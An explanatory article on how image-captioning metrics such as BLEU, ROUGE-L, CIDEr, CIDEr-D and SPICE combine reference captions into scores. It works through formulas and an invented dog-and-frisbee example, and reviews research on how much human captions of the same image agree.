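# What BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE measure in image captions, and how reference captions change the scores

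## What is a caption score meant to measure?

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in a sentence. Researchers usually judge a captioning program by comparing its sentences with ones that people wrote for the same pictures. A formula, called a metric, turns the comparison into a number. BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE are among the most common metrics.

The reference captions used in such a comparison can describe the same image in different ways. In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) collected 50 descriptions of a photograph of a shaggy cow, each from a different person, and printed five. The shortest is "A cow is standing in a field." Two more mention the hair over the animal's face, and one of those also mentions its horns. The other two, "A furry animal with horns roams on the range" and "This horned creature is getting his picture taken", don't use the word "cow".

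Suppose a program writes "a cow standing in a grassy field". Researchers call this sentence the candidate caption and the human sentences the reference captions. Six of the candidate's seven words appear in the first reference, five in each of the two about hair, and at most one in the last two. The candidate is accurate, but it leaves out the horns and the hair, which four of the five writers mentioned in some form. Whether it deserves a high score depends on what the score is meant to measure.

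### Why programs do the scoring

People can rate captions directly, but this is slow and costly. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), which proposed a metric for machine translation, noted that human evaluations could take weeks or months and used labour that could not be reused, while developers wanted to check the effect of changes they made every day. Captioning has the same problem on a larger scale. COCO, the most used captioning dataset, has about 40,000 test images, most with five reference captions each. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) reports that the organisers of a 2015 competition on COCO collected 255,000 human judgements: three answers to each of five questions, for 17 sets of captions. A metric can score another system with almost no extra work.

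The convenience of automatic scores has made human evaluation less common. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 314 papers on English captioning. All of those from 2010 to 2014 included some human evaluation, but the share began to fall the year after COCO appeared. Over the whole period, only 94 papers (29.9%) had people judge the captions. Of those 94, only 19 reported whether the differences were statistically significant, and only 6 reported how far the raters agreed.

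The same survey counted 71 automatic metrics, but five have dominated since 2015: BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. Their dominance has weakened a little. *Rigel* (2026) still describes the five as standard in the literature, whereas *ReflectCAP* (2026), a paper on paragraph-length captions, reports them only as supplementary evidence.

BLEU is the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the references, with a penalty for short candidates. CIDEr is the average similarity between the candidate's n-grams and those of each reference, with rare n-grams counting more. SPICE is the overlap between the objects, attributes and relations stated in the candidate and those stated in all the references together. METEOR, which like BLEU comes from machine translation, counts synonyms as matches. ROUGE, from text summarisation, mainly measures how much of the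 references' wording appears in the candidate.

All five scores compare a caption with descriptions people wrote of the same image, and none uses the image itself. Anderson and colleagues explicitly disregard the image and treat caption evaluation as a purely linguistic task, much like evaluating translations.

### When is a score valid?

Psychologists and educational testers call a score valid if it deserves the meaning people give it. A caption score is valid for a purpose if it varies with the quality its users take it to measure and not with something else. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the two main threats to validity, as the psychologist Messick set them out in 1995: a test may leave out part of the quality, or its scores may depend on something other than the quality. Validity applies to how a score is interpreted and used, so the same metric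 may be valid for one use and misleading for another.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) compares the metric to a surrogate endpoint in medicine. A trial of an AIDS drug may measure the amount of virus in the blood because that is quicker than waiting to see whether patients live longer. This is sensible only if earlier studies have shown that the amount of virus predicts survival. BLEU only counts overlapping words, so it needs the same kind of evidence. Reiter gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He concluded that they support using BLEU to check translation systems during development, but not to judge individual texts or systems for other tasks, such as captioning.

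Measurement theory also separates random error, which varies around the true value and averages out over repeated measurements, from systematic error, which shifts the score in one direction however often the measurement is repeated. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, apply this distinction to programs that generate text. They note that errors can come from the choice of dataset and references as well as from the metric, but set that source aside to study the metrics. It is hard to set aside for captions, because the references are the only evidence about the image that enters the formula.

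### Four things a score might stand for

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, and its first recommendation is to define what is being measured. A caption score could measure at least four things, and a caption can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest quality to measure is whether everything in the caption is true of the image. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) rated this from 1 to 5 and called it "precision". One of their photographs shows an otter with two frisbees, and a program's caption that described a dog playing with a frisbee got 3.

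They gave a separate rating, called "recall", for coverage, which is how much of what matters in the picture the caption mentions. A true caption can still be uninformative. Their deliberately useless example, "there is something on something", would get 5 for truth and 1 for coverage.

Specificity is the degree to which a caption picks out the image it describes. Kasai and colleagues treat it as part of coverage, and ask what picture a caption would lead a reader to imagine. The two overlap, but a caption may name everything important in a photograph of a surfer on a wave and still fit thousands of other photographs. The number on the surfer's vest might identify the picture, though few people would call it important. Some researchers test specificity directly, by retrieval. A matching program uses the caption to rank all the images in the test set, and the result depends on how close to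 the top the right image ranks.

Finally, a score might measure how closely a caption resembles what people typically write. This is more about the people writing captions than about the picture. A caption can be true, thorough and specific even if hardly anyone would have written it.

Which of these qualities matters depends on how the caption will be used. Berger and colleagues observe that a caption written for accessibility has to replace the image, while a caption in a news article usually adds to the image or links it to the story. A blind reader presumably needs truth and coverage first, and someone searching a photo archive for one particular picture needs specificity. According to the same survey, most captioning papers leave the purpose implicit, so it is unclear which quality their scores are meant to measure.

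CIDEr can give very different scores to captions that people rate equally. In a study by Kasai and colleagues, two programs captioned a photograph of a broken fire hydrant whose spray has made a rainbow. One wrote "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street." The other wrote the same sentence with "spraying" in place of "spewing". Raters gave both captions 5 for truth but 3 for coverage, because neither mentions the rainbow. Yet the first had a CIDEr score of 139.2 and the second 205.2. That difference is more than twice the gap between the weakest and strongest of the four programs in the study, whose average scores ranged from 110.7 to 141.8. A person's caption, which mentioned the rainbow and got 5 on both scales, had a CIDEr score of 120.5.

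These scores fail as a measure of coverage in both of the ways Messick described. They don't account for the rainbow, and they depend heavily on a choice of verb that the raters thought immaterial. They may still be valid as a measure of likeness to the references. Both programs captioned the same picture and were scored against the same references, so the gap between their scores can only reflect how well each wording matched what other people had written.

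### What the designers aimed at

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. Closeness is a reasonable stand-in for quality when a source sentence determines what the translator has to say, but a picture leaves the caption writer much more choice. Someone describing a photo of a cow has to decide whether to mention the horns, the hair or the field. When that description is used as a reference, a metric borrowed from translation scores other captions partly on whether they match that decision.

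Anderson and colleagues designed SPICE to approximate human judgement of captions, and assumed that people judge a caption largely by checking its statements. Given "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court", a reader might check that there is a girl, that she is young, that she is standing, and so on. Checking statements comes closer to measuring truth and coverage. But SPICE has no access to the picture, so it checks the statements against the reference captions. It therefore measures truth and coverage only as far as the references are true and complete.

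Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation) to measure how closely a sentence matches the way most people describe the image. Earlier studies had asked people to rate grammar, truth and coverage separately, but those ratings then had to be combined into one number. Vedantam and colleagues argued that measuring similarity to human sentences avoids this problem because the sentences people write already strike some balance between these qualities.

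"CIDEr: Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation" also notes a limit of scoring captions by their similarity to human ones: "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." The paper compared two ways of asking workers to judge a pair of candidate captions. In one, workers read a reference caption, without seeing the picture, and chose the candidate more similar to it. In the other, workers saw the picture and chose the better description. The choices often differed, and workers asked for the better description tended to favour longer sentences.

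Vedantam and colleagues asked the people who wrote the references for descriptions that others were also likely to provide, which is what their metric, CIDEr, rewards. They also told the writers that a good description should help someone recognise the image among similar ones. That requires specific detail, which can conflict with writing what others would write.

An example in the same paper shows how scoring by likeness ranks captions. The researchers took 48 human captions of a man fishing from a canoe and scored each one against the other 47, using single words only. "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake" came first. A caption about a lone fisherman in a canoe with a pole in the water came 46th, below one that placed the man in the sea by a forest (40th), although most of the other writers saw a lake. CIDEr-D, the commonly used version of the metric, also ranked the "lone fisherman"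 caption 46th and put the sea caption 37th. This order is defensible as a ranking by typicality, since few people write "lone fisherman", but it would be hard to defend as a ranking by truth or coverage. Anyone who reads a CIDEr score as a measure of general quality is assuming that the typical caption is also the good one.

### How the references can mislead

Even if a score is meant to measure how closely a caption resembles what people write, a handful of references is a small sample of how people describe a picture. This can make the score inaccurate in two main ways.

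The references may all be generic enough to fit many images. If all five people had written some version of "a cow is standing in a field", mentioning the horns and the hair would not have raised a program's score. A formula that works only from the references cannot tell a true detail that nobody mentioned from an invented one. Berger and colleagues describe a caption that mentions a blanket plainly visible in the picture but absent from the references. A reference-based metric gave the caption a low score. They found that people typically give such captions a middling rating, since the captions are accurate but describe something the raters might not have chosen to mention. *MSD-Score* (2026) argues more generally that reference-based metrics often fail to reward valid content that the references lack.

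The references may also disagree. Sometimes only the words differ. Anderson and colleagues give two COCO captions of one image, "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it", which mean almost the same thing but have no words in common. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) also notes that there are many ways to say essentially the same thing. Sometimes people disagree about what is worth saying, as they did with the cow. No single sentence can closely resemble both the plain report of a cow in a field and the joke about a horned creature having its picture taken, so an average over the references stays low however good the candidate is. A program may describe the cow as well as it describes a bus that everyone calls "a red bus on a street", and still get a much lower score for the cow.

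## How does each metric turn several references into one score?

A candidate caption may be close to one reference and far from the rest, so each metric needs a rule for turning several references into one score. BLEU pools the wording of all the references. METEOR and ROUGE use only the reference that matches best. CIDEr averages the caption's similarity to each reference, and SPICE merges the references into a single description.

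A made-up example shows how much the rule matters. In a photograph, a German shepherd catches a red frisbee in a park while people watch. Two programs write captions, and both captions are true:

- Candidate A: "a dog catching a frisbee"
- Candidate B: "a german shepherd catching a red frisbee"

Three people also describe the photograph. Suppose first that their captions are generic and nearly identical, and then that they are varied:

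| Generic references | Varied references |
|---|---|
| a dog catching a frisbee | a dog catching a frisbee |
| a dog catching a frisbee | a german shepherd leaps in a park |
| a dog jumping for a frisbee | people watch a dog |

Both sets contain candidate A word for word.

### BLEU pools the references

Papineni and colleagues started from precision, the share of the candidate's words that occur in at least one reference. Repeating a word can inflate precision. In their example, the candidate is "the the the the the the the" and the references are "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". Every word of the candidate occurs in a reference, so its precision is 7/7. They therefore limited the credit for each word to the highest number of times it occurs in any one reference, a step called clipping. No reference has "the" more than twice, so the precision drops to 2/7.

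BLEU applies the same rule to runs of two, three and four words. For n-grams of length n, the clipped precision is:

pₙ = clipped matches ÷ number of n-grams in the candidate

BLEU-4 combines the four precisions and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is a geometric mean, which Papineni and colleagues chose because precision falls steeply as n-grams get longer. In an ordinary average, single words would count for much more than longer n-grams.

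The brevity penalty is necessary because a very short candidate can have perfect precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of "of the", which matches a reference completely and translates almost nothing. The penalty is:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the candidate's length and r is the reference length closest to it. Candidates that are too long need no separate penalty, because their extra words already lower the precision.

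Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for a whole test set. BLEU adds up the matches, n-grams and lengths over all the candidates before dividing, so the result is not an average of sentence scores. They expected some sentence scores to be wrong. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily on longer n-grams if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that such errors cancel out when the references come from several translators and are the same for every system.

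On a single caption, BLEU-4 is often zero, because one precision of zero makes the whole product zero. Candidate B shares no run of four words with any reference in either set, so its BLEU-4 is 0 in both. BLEU-2, which stops at pairs of words, is more useful for this example:

BLEU-2 = BP × √(p₁ × p₂)

Candidate A gets 1.00 with either set, since one reference contains all its words and word pairs. With the generic references, four of candidate B's seven words match ("a" twice, "catching" and "frisbee"), and so does one of its six word pairs, "catching a". B gets no penalty because it is longer than any reference, so its score is √(4/7 × 1/6) = 0.31. With the varied references, "german" and "shepherd" also match, and so do the pairs "a german" and "german shepherd". The score rises to √(6/7 × 3/6) = 0.65.

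No single reference would have given B that score. The caption about the park would give it 0.44 on its own, and "a dog catching a frisbee" would give it 0.31. Vedantam and colleagues describe BLEU as taking a maximum over matches with whole sentences, but the formula in their appendix takes the maximum separately for each n-gram, so a candidate can match n-grams from several people's captions. The number of people who used a phrase also makes no difference. If one writer in three mentions a German shepherd, matching those words adds as much to the score as it would if all three had.

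The brevity penalty depends on the references in a similar way, since one short reference can raise the score of a short caption. The caption "a dog" has perfect precision with both sets. The shortest generic reference has five words, so the penalty reduces the score to e^(1 − 5/2) = 0.22. The varied references include "People watch a dog", which has four words, so with that set the score is e^(1 − 4/2) = 0.37.

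BLEU does not directly measure recall, the share of the references' content that the candidate contains. Papineni and colleagues left it out because multiple references can word the same idea differently. In their example, the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" contains more of the references' words than "I always do", but is clearly worse. Papineni and colleagues considered grouping synonyms and measuring recall over concepts instead of words, but thought this would be complicated because references also differ in length, wording and word order.

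### METEOR and ROUGE-L keep the best match

*METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) avoids the problem by scoring the candidate against each reference separately and reporting only the best score. Lin's *ROUGE* uses the same rule for ROUGE-L, the version most common in captioning.

METEOR pairs words in the candidate caption with words in a reference caption. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes a version that pairs identical words, words with the same stem, synonyms and listed paraphrases. METEOR then combines precision and recall, and lowers the score if the matching words are scattered or in a different order.

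ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall, R, is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference. Precision, P, is the same length divided by that of the candidate. Chen and colleagues give the formula that the COCO evaluation server uses to combine them:

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P), with β = 1.2

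Candidate B and "a dog catching a frisbee" share the four words "a … catching a frisbee", so R is 4/5, P is 4/7 and the score is 0.69. No other reference in either set matches B more closely, so B gets 0.69 with both sets. Candidate A gets 1.00 with both. The other two people could have written almost any caption without changing these scores.

### CIDEr averages over the references

CIDEr aims to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people write, so it compares the candidate with every reference and averages the similarity scores. Vedantam and colleagues argued that METEOR improves less with a large set of references because it uses only the reference that best matches the candidate.

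CIDEr first reduces words to their stems, so that "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all become "fish". It then counts the n-grams in each sentence and multiplies each count by a rarity weight:

rarity weight = log (images in the dataset ÷ images with the n-gram in at least one reference)

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images. A word that occurs in the references of every image has a weight of log 1 = 0. A word that occurs in the references of 100 images has a weight of 2.3, and one that occurs for only a single image has a weight of 6.9. The weighting is meant to give less credit for words such as "a" that carry little information about the picture. The weights are computed from the dataset's references, so the same word can count for more in one dataset than in another.

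Each sentence is now a list of weighted counts, which can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each n-gram. The program measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = sum of (candidate's value × reference's value) ÷ (candidate's length × reference's length)

"Length" here means the length of the arrow, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The cosine is 1 if the two sentences contain the same n-grams in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none with a weight above zero. With m references, the score for n-grams of length n is:

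CIDErₙ = (cosine with reference 1 + … + cosine with reference m) ÷ m

The full CIDEr score is the average of CIDEr₁, CIDEr₂, CIDEr₃ and CIDEr₄.

This example uses only single words to show how the averaging works. The assumed rarity weights are 0 for "a", "in" and "for", 2 for "dog", 5 for "german" and "shepherd", and 3 for every other word. Candidate A then has the values 2 for "dog", 3 for "catching" and 3 for "frisbee", so its vector has length √(4 + 9 + 9) = √22.

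With the generic references, A has a cosine of 1 with each of its two copies. It shares "dog" and "frisbee" with "a dog jumping for a frisbee", which also has length √22, so that cosine is (4 + 9)/22 = 0.59. The average is 0.86. With the varied references, A has a cosine of 1 with its one copy. Its cosine with the caption about the park is 0, because the only word they share is "a". It shares "dog" with "people watch a dog", for a cosine of 4/22 = 0.18. The average is 0.39.

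Candidate B's vector has a length of √77, mostly because of the two rare words. Its cosine is 0.44 with "a dog catching a frisbee" and 0.22 with "a dog jumping for a frisbee", and its average over the generic references is 0.36. With the varied references, B has a cosine of 0.69 with the caption about the park, where "german" and "shepherd" match, but it shares only "a" with "people watch a dog". Its average rises only to 0.38. One close match raised B's BLEU-2 from 0.31 to 0.65, but in CIDEr a poor match with another reference cancels most of the gain.

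A word that no reference contains adds nothing to the cosine numerator but still increases the length of the candidate's vector, which lowers the score. In *Source code for xmodaler.scorer.cider*, Lin and Vedantam treat an n-gram missing from every reference in the dataset as if it occurred for one image, which gives it the largest possible weight.

Vedantam and colleagues also tested a version of CIDEr that keeps the best match instead of the average. It was slightly worse at predicting which of two captions people would find more similar to the references. The test somewhat favoured averaging, because the winner was the caption that people chose for more of the references. Removing the rarity weights made the predictions much worse than switching to the best match did.

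### How CIDEr-D changes the formula

Vedantam and colleagues worried that people would build programs to get high CIDEr scores with bad captions. The basic formula can give a higher score to a long sentence that repeats high-confidence words. It also doesn't penalize the wrong form of a word, because stemming removes the difference between singular and plural or between tenses. The researchers designed CIDEr-D to be harder to exploit, and it became the version on the COCO server.

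CIDEr-D compares words without stemming. It also clips repeated n-grams, as BLEU does, but separately for each reference. Finally, it multiplies each comparison by a penalty for any difference in length:

length penalty = e^(−d² ÷ (2 × 6²))

d is the difference in length, in words, between the candidate and that reference. The curve is Gaussian, or bell-shaped, and the 6 (sigma in the formula) sets its width. A difference of one word leaves 99% of the similarity, two words 95%, six words 61% and twelve words 14%. Unlike BLEU's penalty, this one applies to long candidates as well as short ones and takes every reference into account.

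For n-grams of length n, the full formula is:

CIDEr-Dₙ = 10 × average over the references of (length penalty × clipped cosine)

The clipped cosine replaces the candidate's value in the numerator with the reference's value whenever the reference's is smaller. The denominator still uses the candidate's unclipped vector length, so repetition lowers the score.

If a program writes candidate A twice in a row, as "a dog catching a frisbee a dog catching a frisbee", every count doubles. The direction of the arrow doesn't change, so the single-word CIDEr score with the generic references is still 0.86. In CIDEr-D, clipping halves each cosine and the length penalty lowers it further, so the doubled caption gets 3.1 compared with 8.6 for A.

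That calculation uses whole-number counts, as Lin and Vedantam's code does. The published formula first divides each count by the number of n-grams in the sentence. This doesn't change an ordinary cosine, but it would make the clipping almost useless against this trick. The doubled caption contains each word in the same proportion as the original, so with the division it would score more than 6.

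The factor of 10 only changes the scale, making the highest possible CIDEr-D score 10. Vedantam and colleagues added it to make the scores look more like those of other metrics. Papers usually also multiply the result by 100, so the score of 139.2 for the first fire hydrant caption in the study by Kasai and colleagues means an average similarity of about 0.14 after clipping and the length penalty.

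On ordinary captions the two versions largely agree. Vedantam and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between them, where 1 means they rank the captions identically. In the dog example, the single-word CIDEr-D scores are 8.6 and 3.9 for candidate A, and 3.5 and 3.7 for candidate B. These are almost the same as the CIDEr scores when divided by 10.

### SPICE merges the references

Anderson and colleagues objected to counting n-grams at all. They illustrated the problem with two COCO captions of very different images:

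- "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court."
- "A giraffe standing on top of a green field."

Both captions contain "standing on top of a". If the giraffe caption is the candidate and the other is its only reference, BLEU-4 is 0.42, although they share no object or place. Candidate B, which describes its photograph correctly, has a BLEU-4 of 0. CIDEr's rarity weights should reduce the problem because the shared words are common, but they don't remove it.

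The opposite error happens when two captions describe the same image but share no words, as with the pot of diced veggies and the pan of chopped vegetables. BLEU and CIDEr would both give one caption a score of 0 against the other.

SPICE compares what the captions state instead of how they are worded. A program called a parser works out the grammar of each caption, and a set of rules turns the result into short statements called tuples. A tuple may name an object, give an object an attribute, or relate two objects. Anderson and colleagues list six tuples for the caption about the girl:

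- Objects: (girl), (court)
- Attributes: (girl, young), (girl, standing), (court, tennis)
- Relation: (girl, on-top-of, court)

Numbers are attributes too. A caption that mentions three dogs instead of two therefore contains one wrong tuple, not an extra dog.

The program does the same for every reference and merges the results. It keeps each distinct tuple once and combines objects whose names are synonyms. Then it counts how many of the candidate's tuples occur in the merged set. Precision is the share of the candidate's tuples that match, and recall is the share of the merged reference tuples that match. SPICE is the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1:

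SPICE = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The same formula is easier to work with in this form:

SPICE = 2 × matching tuples ÷ (candidate's tuples + merged reference tuples)

Two words match if they have the same dictionary form or if WordNet, a database of English word meanings, lists them as synonyms. Every part of a tuple has to match. Anderson and colleagues give no partial credit because relations such as "in" and "on" are so common that they arguably deserve no credit when they link the wrong objects. The giraffe caption gets 0 against the tennis court caption because (giraffe, standing) and (girl, standing) are different tuples.

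SPICE works less well on the pot and pan captions. Suppose the parser finds six tuples in the pot caption and seven in the pan caption, and WordNet links "veggies" to "vegetables" but not "pot" to "pan" or "diced" to "chopped". Then only one tuple matches, and the score is 2/13 = 0.15. Because attribute and relation tuples include object names, one missed synonym can prevent several tuples from matching.

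Merging also removes any record of how many people mentioned something. Anderson and colleagues print five reference captions of two women in a small store. All five mention the women, four mention a table, and only one says the table is white. In the merged set, (woman) and (table, white) each count once, so a candidate gains as much by matching one person's remark about the colour as by mentioning the women. Ignoring its rarity weights, CIDEr would give more credit for what the five writers agree on.

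In the dog example, the hand-made tuples for candidate A are (dog), (frisbee) and (dog, catch, frisbee). The merged generic references have four tuples, the same three plus (dog, jump-for, frisbee). A's score is 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 4) = 0.86.

The varied references contain nine distinct tuples:

- From "a dog catching a frisbee": (dog), (frisbee), (dog, catch, frisbee)
- From "a german shepherd leaps in a park": (shepherd), (shepherd, german), (park), (shepherd, leap-in, park)
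- From "people watch a dog": (people), (people, watch, dog), with (dog) already counted

All three of A's tuples still match, but its score falls to 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 9) = 0.50.

Candidate B has five tuples: (shepherd), (shepherd, german), (frisbee), (frisbee, red) and (shepherd, catch, frisbee). Only (frisbee) matches the generic references, so B gets 2 × 1 ÷ (5 + 4) = 0.22. A German shepherd is a kind of dog, but "shepherd" isn't a synonym of "dog", so even (shepherd, catch, frisbee) doesn't match. With the varied references, (shepherd) and (shepherd, german) match as well, and B gets 2 × 3 ÷ (5 + 9) = 0.43.

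The real parser may produce different tuples, which would change the scores. If it treated "german shepherd" as the name of one object, B's score with the varied references would drop from 0.43 to 0.33, while A's would rise from 0.50 to 0.55. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that turning sentences into statements remains difficult and hope that better parsers will improve the metric. Their software, *Semantic Propositional Image Caption Evaluation (SPICE)*, can include each caption's tuples in the output, so users can check what the parser found.

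SPICE comes close to the recall over concepts that Papineni and colleagues considered too complicated for BLEU. Because it merges synonyms, a caption doesn't, in principle, need both "always" and "invariably". Merging synonyms doesn't help when writers mention different things. With the varied references, a caption must mention the dog, the frisbee, the park and the people to get full recall, although none of the three writers mentioned all four.

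### The same captions with different references

These are the scores of the two candidates with each set of references:

| Metric | A, generic references | A, varied references | B, generic references | B, varied references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| CIDEr (single words, without the factor of 10) | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
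| SPICE (hand-made tuples) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Candidate A matches a reference word for word in both sets, and it describes the photograph equally well. But its CIDEr score falls by more than half and its SPICE score by about two-fifths when the other two people write different captions. BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L don't fall, because one exact match is enough for a full score on either metric.

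A's CIDEr score is also far higher than B's with the generic references, but almost equal to it with the varied ones. The exact numbers depend on the invented weights and on having only three references. The same shift can happen with real captions, because the formulas combine them in the same way.

An average over varied references stays low for any candidate, because its arrow cannot point in several directions at once. For n-grams of a given length, the highest possible CIDEr score is:

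ceiling = √(average cosine between the references)

The average covers every pairing of the references, including each reference with itself. CIDEr takes the dot product of the candidate's unit vector and the average of the references' unit vectors, so the result can't be larger than the length of that average vector. This ceiling is 0.90 for the generic references and 0.61 for the varied ones. It would be 0.45 for five references with no weighted words in common.

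Even an exact copy of one reference may fall well short of this ceiling. A third candidate, "people watch a german shepherd catching a frisbee", combines parts of all three varied references. It scores higher than A on single-word CIDEr (0.49 to 0.39) and on SPICE (0.53 to 0.50). Its BLEU-2 score is 0.93, slightly lower than A's, because no reference contains the pair "shepherd catching".

The highest SPICE score a caption can get depends on how many statements it makes. If it makes k statements and all of them match, its score is 2k ÷ (k + N), where N is the number of merged reference tuples. Candidate A makes three statements and all of them match, so it gets the highest score possible for three statements, which is 0.86 with the generic references and 0.50 with the varied ones. Its score falls only because the varied references contain more distinct tuples, and a program could avoid the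 fall only by writing a caption with more correct statements.

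## How much do people's captions of the same image differ, and why?

The dog example used invented references, but real ones differ just as widely. Jas and Parikh (2015), in *Image Specificity*, collected five captions for each of 888 photographs and measured how alike they were. Five captions form ten pairs, and the measure is the average over all of them:

reference agreement = sum of the similarities between pairs ÷ number of pairs

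Jas and Parikh called this "image specificity". "Reference agreement" is a clearer name, because five generic captions can agree perfectly.

The researchers measured similarity in two ways. In the first, three people rated each pair of captions from 1 (very different) to 10 (very similar), and the researchers rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1. The raters did not see the photograph or know that both captions described the same one, so they could judge only the text. In the second, a program used WordNet to match each word with the word closest in meaning in the other caption, then averaged these similarities, giving rarer words more weight. The program's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings. One rater's scores correlated with those of the other two at 0.72, so the program's scores matched people's ratings almost as well as one person's did.

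Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Jas and Parikh print these examples, among others:

- A snowy mountain (0.89): "A snowy mountain", "A mountain with snow"
- Children in an arcade (0.59): "some kids in an arcade", "Kids are playing racing games"
- A house (0.37): "A house with a porch", "House with really green grass"
- The inside of an airport (0.11): "People waiting at an airport", "A large bowling rink"

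Captions can have a low average similarity because the writers emphasised different things or because some made mistakes, and the average does not show which. The house and the airport both have low scores, but for different reasons. Everyone recognised the house, but one writer mentioned the grass, two the porch and another the colours. The writers describing the airport disagreed about what kind of building it was.

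Captions with high agreement can still be specific. In *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the same measure to their own dataset. The captions for a packet of chili seasoning scored 0.91, and all five named the product, which the writers could read on the label.

Five captions are also a small sample. Jas and Parikh collected a second set of five for 222 of the photographs and had people rate how well those captions agreed. The correlation between the two sets' agreement scores was only 0.54, although the correlation between raters who judged the same captions was 0.76. Some of the apparent difference between images therefore comes from who happened to write the captions. The same uncertainty affects COCO's sets of five references.

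### Why some images get more similar captions

Jas and Parikh found that captions agreed more for images with people in them, and less for images of ordinary buildings and blue skies. Agreement was weakly correlated with the median size of the objects (0.16), and more strongly with the presence of the kinds of object that people usually mention when they see them (0.31) and with how memorable the image was (0.33). The number of objects in the image and the average length of the captions made no difference.

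When Jas and Parikh trained a program to predict from the image alone how much people's captions of it agree, its predictions correlated only weakly with the measured values, at 0.20 to 0.25 for photographs. The small number of captions per image cannot fully explain the weak correlation, because the 0.20 comes from PASCAL-50S, a dataset Vedantam and colleagues collected with 50 captions per image. For simple clip-art scenes, where the program had a list of the objects and their positions, the correlation was 0.35.

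People's descriptions of the same image agree much more for some images than for others. *Describing Images Fast and Slow* (Takmaz, Pezzelle and Fernández, 2024) studied recordings of 45 Dutch speakers who described COCO images aloud while a device tracked their eyes. Each of the 307 images had about 15 descriptions. The researchers scored each description with BLEU-2, using the other descriptions of the image as references. The average score for an image ranged from 0.25 to 0.81.

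Descriptions were more alike when speakers started talking sooner, chose the same first noun and looked at similar parts of the image. The rank correlations were moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. On average, speakers took 1.7 seconds to begin describing one image and 7.1 seconds for another, which also had the most varied first nouns. For a crowded pier, speakers began with 11 different nouns, including the Dutch words for "pier", "street", "place" and "entrance". These choices led to different sentences, such as one about a busy pier and another about the entrance to an aquarium. Takmaz and colleagues also tried to predict the variation with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The correlation was weak, at 0.34, but somewhat higher than Jas and Parikh's for photographs.

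People also agree on some words more than others. Chen and colleagues found that if one of COCO's writers used "elephant" for an image, others usually did too. An elephant is hard to ignore and has no other common name. Writers used "bright" much less consistently. Chen and colleagues modelled this by estimating, for each word, the probability that a person uses it when the thing it refers to is in the picture. The probability is high for nouns such as "elephant" and "tennis" and lower for verbs and adjectives.

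Jas and Parikh suggested that captions of ambiguous images should perhaps be penalized less for not matching the references. BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE don't make this allowance, although agreement among the references can greatly affect their scores. Jas and Parikh tested a similar idea in image search. Their program ranked 1,000 images by how closely one stored caption for each matched a user's description. When the program also used each image's other captions to estimate how close a match to expect, the average rank of the right image improved from 50.8 to 44.7, but this adjustment only began to help with 17 captions per image. Estimating the adjustment from the image alone improved the average rank only to 49.7.

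### Instructions to the writers

*On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) attributes the variation between captions partly to differences between writers and partly to instructions that omit the purpose of the descriptions. Writers who don't know the purpose have to guess how much detail to give.

COCO's caption writers had to describe "all the important parts of the scene" in at least eight words, without starting with "There is". They were not allowed to describe "unimportant details", give people proper names, or guess what someone was saying or what happened before or afterwards.

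Several of these rules encourage generic captions. A writer told to leave out unimportant details will probably leave out the number on a surfer's vest. Under the rule about names, a famous tennis player becomes "a man" or "a woman". The eight-word minimum encourages more detail, since it excludes captions as bare as "A snowy mountain". But COCO's captions average only 10.5 words, so most writers did not go far beyond the minimum.

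Caption writers often leave out text that appears in an image. *TextCaps* (Sidorov, Hu and colleagues, 2020) used text-recognition software to compare COCO's captions with its images. The software found text in 12.7% of the images, but only 2.7% of the captions included any of it, usually a common word such as "stop". Sidorov and colleagues attribute this to COCO's instructions to describe the important parts and leave out unimportant details. For their own dataset, they chose images that contained text and asked writers for a sentence that required reading it. One writer described "A tile wall with a red circle on it reading Mornington Crescent". A writer following COCO's instructions could have stopped at the red circle and left out the words that identify the London station.

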